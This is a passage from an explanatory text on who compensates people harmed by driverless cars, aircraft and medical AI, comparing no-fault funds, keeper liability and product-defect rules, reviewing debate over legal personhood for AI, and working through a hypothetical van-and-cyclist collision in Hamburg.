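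Compensation funds can pay injured people even when no maker is liable. New Zealand's public scheme has paid for accidental injuries since 1974, whoever caused them, and in return people generally cannot sue for compensation. It also covers some injuries from medical treatment. The EU directive lets countries use funds for people who cannot get compensation because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent.

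| Scheme | Who pays first? | Who may face a claim afterwards? | Does the injured person get paid if nobody was in control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British insurer-first rule | The vehicle's insurer | The maker, or anyone else legally responsible | Yes, if the vehicle was driving itself and caused the accident |
| German keeper liability | The keeper, through an insurer | The maker, or a driver at fault | Yes, up to the limit |
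| Montreal Convention | The airline | The maker of the aircraft or a part | Yes in the first tier, but not always in the second |
| New Zealand's scheme | The public fund | Usually nobody, for compensation | Yes, if the scheme covers the injury |

No-fault schemes can close the gap in compensation, but they do not by themselves explain what went wrong or establish who is to blame. Insurers can help to do both if they try to recover their payouts from the maker. Suppose the same fault in a car's software injures 500 people, who lose €20,000 each. None of them could afford an investigation costing €1 million, but an insurer that has paid out €10 million has good reason to commission one. New Zealand's scheme largely removes the pressure that such claims put on makers, so regulators there have to provide it.

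### Machines as legal persons

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would be responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, and the Commission never proposed such a law. In 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

The idea has some precedent, because a legal person does not have to be human or conscious. A company can own property and defend a lawsuit. In admiralty law, a claimant can sue a ship, and a court can sell it to pay the debt.

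*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can grant separately. A court could then hold an AI agent responsible without deciding whether it is conscious. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) argues for letting future AI systems with goals of their own hold property and make contracts, because they would then have more reason to cooperate with people. This argument does not apply to a program that reads X-rays, because such a program has no goals of its own.

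Bryson, Diamantis and Grant object in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that people could use an artificial person to escape their own liability. Suppose a driverless car is a legal person with €1 million of its own, and it causes €3 million of harm. The victims lose €2 million unless the maker must pay the rest, in which case the car's personhood achieves nothing that insurance would not. A ship usually keeps its value after a collision, but a diagnostic model with a proven dangerous fault may be worth nothing.

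Legal personhood might be useful for an AI agent whose owner nobody can find, but cars, aircraft and medical devices have known makers. Utah, which lets Doctronic's software renew prescriptions, has banned legal personhood for AI since 2024.

### One collision under three rules

In a hypothetical case, a driverless delivery van in Hamburg hits a cyclist carrying a large mirror because the van's frozen network classifies the reflection as open road. Her losses come to €400,000.

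To claim for fault, she has to show that the van's operator or maker took too little care. The operator followed the manual. The maker tested the van over three million kilometres, but no one carrying a mirror appeared in those tests. A court could easily decide that both were careful enough, in which case she would get no compensation.

Under the new directive, she can argue that the van was defective because the public is entitled to expect a van not to drive into a cyclist in daylight. The court can order the maker to disclose the van's recordings and test results. If the court considers the collision an obvious malfunction, the maker has to prove that the van was not defective. The maker may then argue that nobody could have discovered the fault, and she can reply that engineers have long known that reflections cause camera errors. She would probably win the full €400,000, but it might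 take years.

Under keeper liability, the operator's insurer owes her the money because the van injured her while it was in operation. She does not have to wait for anyone to examine the network. If she were half to blame because she rode through a red light, she would get €200,000.

The insurer can then try to recover its money from the maker. If it takes over her claim, it may be able to use the directive's rules on evidence. But if the insurer and the maker settle privately, she may never learn that the van mistook the mirror for open road.
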